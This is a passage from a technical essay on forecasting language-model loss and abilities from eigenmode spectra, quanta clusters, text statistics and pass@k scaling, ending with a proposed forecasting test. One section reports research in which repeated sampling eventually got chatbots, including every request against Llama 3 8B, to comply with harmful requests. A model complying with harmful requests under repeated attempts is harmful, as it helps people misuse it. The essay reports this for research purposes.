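| 90% | 9.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 9.4 | 5.8 |

Predictions from frozen modes were useless early in training and accurate near the end. Even then, the test extended the run by only about a tenth, while a capability forecast may have to extend it by a factor of ten or more. The learning rate was also falling towards the end, which made the parameters less likely to leave the region where the approximation holds. The approximation was poor in runs with a constant learning rate.

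A forecast of the loss needs the distribution of rates, and of the loss at those rates, to keep its shape, but it may not need individual modes to stay fixed. The eigenvalue spectrum changed little between the middle and the end of training. Velikanov and Yarotsky found something similar in a small network whose kernel changed considerably during training, while the exponent of its eigenvalues stayed at the predicted 5/4. Whether the distribution of loss over the modes is equally stable is unknown. Forecasting a particular capability is more demanding because it depends on what the individual modes do.

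The cutoffs are even less certain. To find the cutoff that model size imposes, researchers would have to measure deep spectra for a series of models and see how the end of the tail moves. To find the data cutoff, they would have to vary the amount of distinct training text. Measuring a trained model's spectrum on more text would not reveal it. Meterez and colleagues got nearly the same spectrum with 10 million and 100 million tokens, which shows only that the smaller sample was large enough to measure one trained model.

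### From modes to abilities

The eigenvectors themselves reveal little about abilities. In Meterez and colleagues' model, the eigenvectors in the slow tail are spread across all types of layers, roughly in proportion to each type's parameter count, so their location does not link them to a recognisable function.

Michaud and colleagues looked for the discrete skills that their theory calls quanta. If a model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, the gradients of the loss on those tokens should point in similar directions. They calculated gradients for 10,000 tokens in a Pythia model with 19 million parameters and grouped tokens with similar gradients, using 400 clusters in one version. Many clusters made sense, such as one that contained predictions of the next number in a sequence, although the numbers differed. Most clusters, though, contained a single token that recurred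 for a consistent reason.

The sizes of the clusters give a rough estimate of how often the model uses each skill. The Pythia models' loss fell as model size to the power −α, with α = 0.083, so if the theory is right, cluster size should fall as rank to the power −(α+1), or −1.083. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the theory but is too imprecise for forecasting. It allows values of α from 0.04 to 0.44, so a model ten times as large could have anywhere from 91 to 36 percent of the original reducible loss.

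The choice of tokens is a greater limitation. Michaud and colleagues used only tokens that the model already predicted confidently and correctly, with a loss below 0.1 nats, so their clusters show skills the model has rather than the missing ones a forecaster needs to identify. Clusters from a large model might show what smaller models have yet to learn, but the method takes a lot of compute and still would not identify skills that the largest existing model lacks.

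Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a capability from how often it would help to predict the training text. Suppose a model trained on 10 billion tokens has just learned the skills that are useful once in a million tokens. Each of those skills has come up 10,000 times. If every skill needs the same number of examples, one that is useful once in 10 million tokens will need 100 billion tokens of training. Counting how often a skill would be useful is feasible for adding three-digit numbers, but hard for planning a research project. They concede that some skills may depend on others, in which case frequency alone would not determine the order of learning.

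Hu and colleagues' token-level predictor learns from the accuracy curves of earlier models rather than from modes, so it cannot be used to identify which modes an entirely new ability depends on.

### Exponents from the text itself

Researchers may be able to measure some of the necessary information in the training text, without a large model. Cagnetta and colleagues predict the data exponent from how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as context grows and how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. They measured the correlations by counting pairs of tokens.

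The correlation exponent was 0.88 ± 0.06 for a collection of simple stories and 0.94 ± 0.16 for Wikipedia articles. The predicted loss exponents are therefore 0.185 ± 0.013 and 0.141 ± 0.025, and most fits to real learning curves overlapped these ranges. For Wikipedia, ten times as much data should leave 72 percent of the reducible loss, with a range of 68 to 77 percent, which is a useful forecast given that nobody fitted it to a scaling curve.

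The counts can also indicate that the loss exponent may change. In the Wikipedia text, the decline in correlations changes slope at a distance of about 32 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues used the slope at shorter distances because their models had too little data to make use of longer ones. If the theory is correct, the exponent could change once models have enough data to use longer distances, and earlier loss curves would not predict the change.

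According to the theory, ten times as much Wikipedia text extends the usable distance by a factor of 3.4. The experiments reached distances of a few tens of tokens, while leading models have contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. The paper leaves open whether the theory holds at that scale.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from word frequencies instead. It derives power laws for how vocabulary and then entropy grow with text length, and from there a scaling law for loss. It lists the assumptions each step requires but leaves the numerical values of the exponents to future work. Both approaches predict the overall slope, but neither identifies the modes behind it or connects them to abilities.

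### A case where measuring the distribution worked

The closest working precedent concerns repeated attempts at a task instead of training. In 2024, two teams found that when a model can try each problem many times, its average failure rate falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why the average follows a power law when the failure rate on each individual problem should not.

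If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems with Pythia models and on 159 harmful requests to leading chatbots, where success meant getting the chatbot to comply.

The power law comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10 percent after nine attempts and 1 percent after 99. A problem with a success rate of one half has a failure rate of only 0.2 percent after nine attempts, so nearly all the remaining failures come from a small number of very hard problems.

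Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate falls with the number of attempts k as k^(−b) if the density of problems with a small success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, only distributions of this kind produce the power law. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), so this is again the sum of exponential modes, with the success rate in place of the mode's rate and the number of attempts in place of training time.

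Every harmful request succeeded against one small model, Llama 3 8B, within the number of attempts allowed. No requests were nearly impossible for this model, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The distribution of success rates explained both this exception and the usual power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues then used the distribution to forecast. The usual method fits a straight line to the average on logarithmic axes. Their method estimates the success rate on each problem from a limited number of attempts, fits a smooth distribution to these rates, and calculates the average for larger numbers of attempts. Problems without a single success are difficult because their true success rates are unknown. However, the number of such problems is known, and the fitted distribution has to reproduce it.

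On artificial data with a known exponent, the new method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line fit's, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts to reach the same accuracy. On the real data, both methods gave similar exponents when they used all the attempts.

In a follow-up, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain how extrapolating a straight line can fail. Suppose the average failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. The first term is larger for small k, and a straight line on log-log axes through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts a failure rate of 0.4 percent after 1,000 attempts. The true rate is 2.6 percent, because the second term, which shrinks more slowly, is by then the larger one. Extrapolating a loss curve carries the same risk.

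Kazdan and colleagues also found that the earlier method put too many problems among the hardest. They replaced it with a fit to the counts of successes and failures, and gave more of the attempts to the hardest problems. They tested forecasts from 10,000 attempts in total against results from 10,000 attempts per problem. Its forecasts were much more accurate than those of the older methods. The benefit of concentrating attempts on hard problems was clear only in artificial data.

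Forecasting a training run is harder than forecasting the results of repeated attempts at a set of problems. The model stays the same between attempts, and the attempts are independent by design, whereas training changes the features and the modes can influence one another. Researchers also have the complete list of problems and can test each one separately, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's modes. Rare successes are hard to forecast even for repeated attempts. After n attempts, a problem with a success rate of 1/(10n) has only about a 10 percent chance of having been solved at least once, and a mode with a rate of 1/(10T) has an equally small effect at time T.

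### A test that could settle the matter

Researchers could run a fair test of mode-based forecasting with existing methods. They could start with a model like that of Meterez and colleagues, trained on 3 billion tokens, and use it to forecast the results of a second run on 30 billion tokens. Both runs should use the same architecture, the same source of fresh text and the same rule for the learning rate.

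During the short run, the team would measure the eigenvalues and the loss in each mode at several checkpoints, with at least three random seeds. If the distribution drifts, they would have to extrapolate the drift too. From the final measurement and the planned learning rates, they would calculate the loss remaining in each mode after 30 billion tokens, and add an estimate for gradient noise. Before starting the long run, they would publish the predicted loss with an uncertainty range, the code and the scoring rule.

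The forecast from the modes should be compared mainly with a power law plus a constant, fitted to the final losses of several shorter runs. It should also be compared with the law of Luo and colleagues, because the learning rate also shapes the curve. All the methods should use the same amount of computation, because by the estimate above, calculating the eigenvalues and the loss in each mode just once would take as much computation as training on 48 billion tokens, more than the long run itself. At this size, the test can show only whether the method works. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the same two calculations would take about 3 percent of the computation used for training, if the memory problem were solved.

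The score should be the error as a share of the actual fall in loss between the two runs, which avoids having to know the irreducible loss. One target run would not be enough, because a good spectrum and a straight line give the same forecast if the power law continues. Some target runs should therefore include a deliberate break, created by using artificial text with a limited number of skills, a model too small for its data, or a small dataset that repeats, for example. The differences should be easy to detect. According to the Chinchilla formula, about 0.9 nats of the loss at 3 billion tokens is due to limited training. If the slow modes were missing, as in the earlier example with frozen modes, the loss at 30 billion tokens would be about 0.09 nats above the power law, or about 90 times the variation between random seeds.

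After the long run, the team should measure the spectrum again. If the forecast failed and the spectrum had changed shape, feature learning would be the likely cause. If the spectrum had kept its shape, the more likely cause would be the assumption that the modes decay independently, or the estimate of the noise. Repeating the test with different model sizes and amounts of distinct text would show how the cutoffs change.

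Capabilities need a separate prediction. For each of several dozen types of test question, the team could calculate the gradient of the loss on the correct answers and compare it with the training gradient along each eigenvector. Learning a mode should lower the loss on those questions if the two gradients point the same way along its eigenvector, and raise it if they point in opposite directions. Before the long run, the team would publish a ranking of the question types by expected improvement, and afterwards compare it with a ranking from extrapolated accuracy. A model that answers none of the questions correctly still has a gradient on the correct answers, so the method could be applied where accuracy gives no signal. The method would miss any ability that depends on features the network has not yet begun to form.
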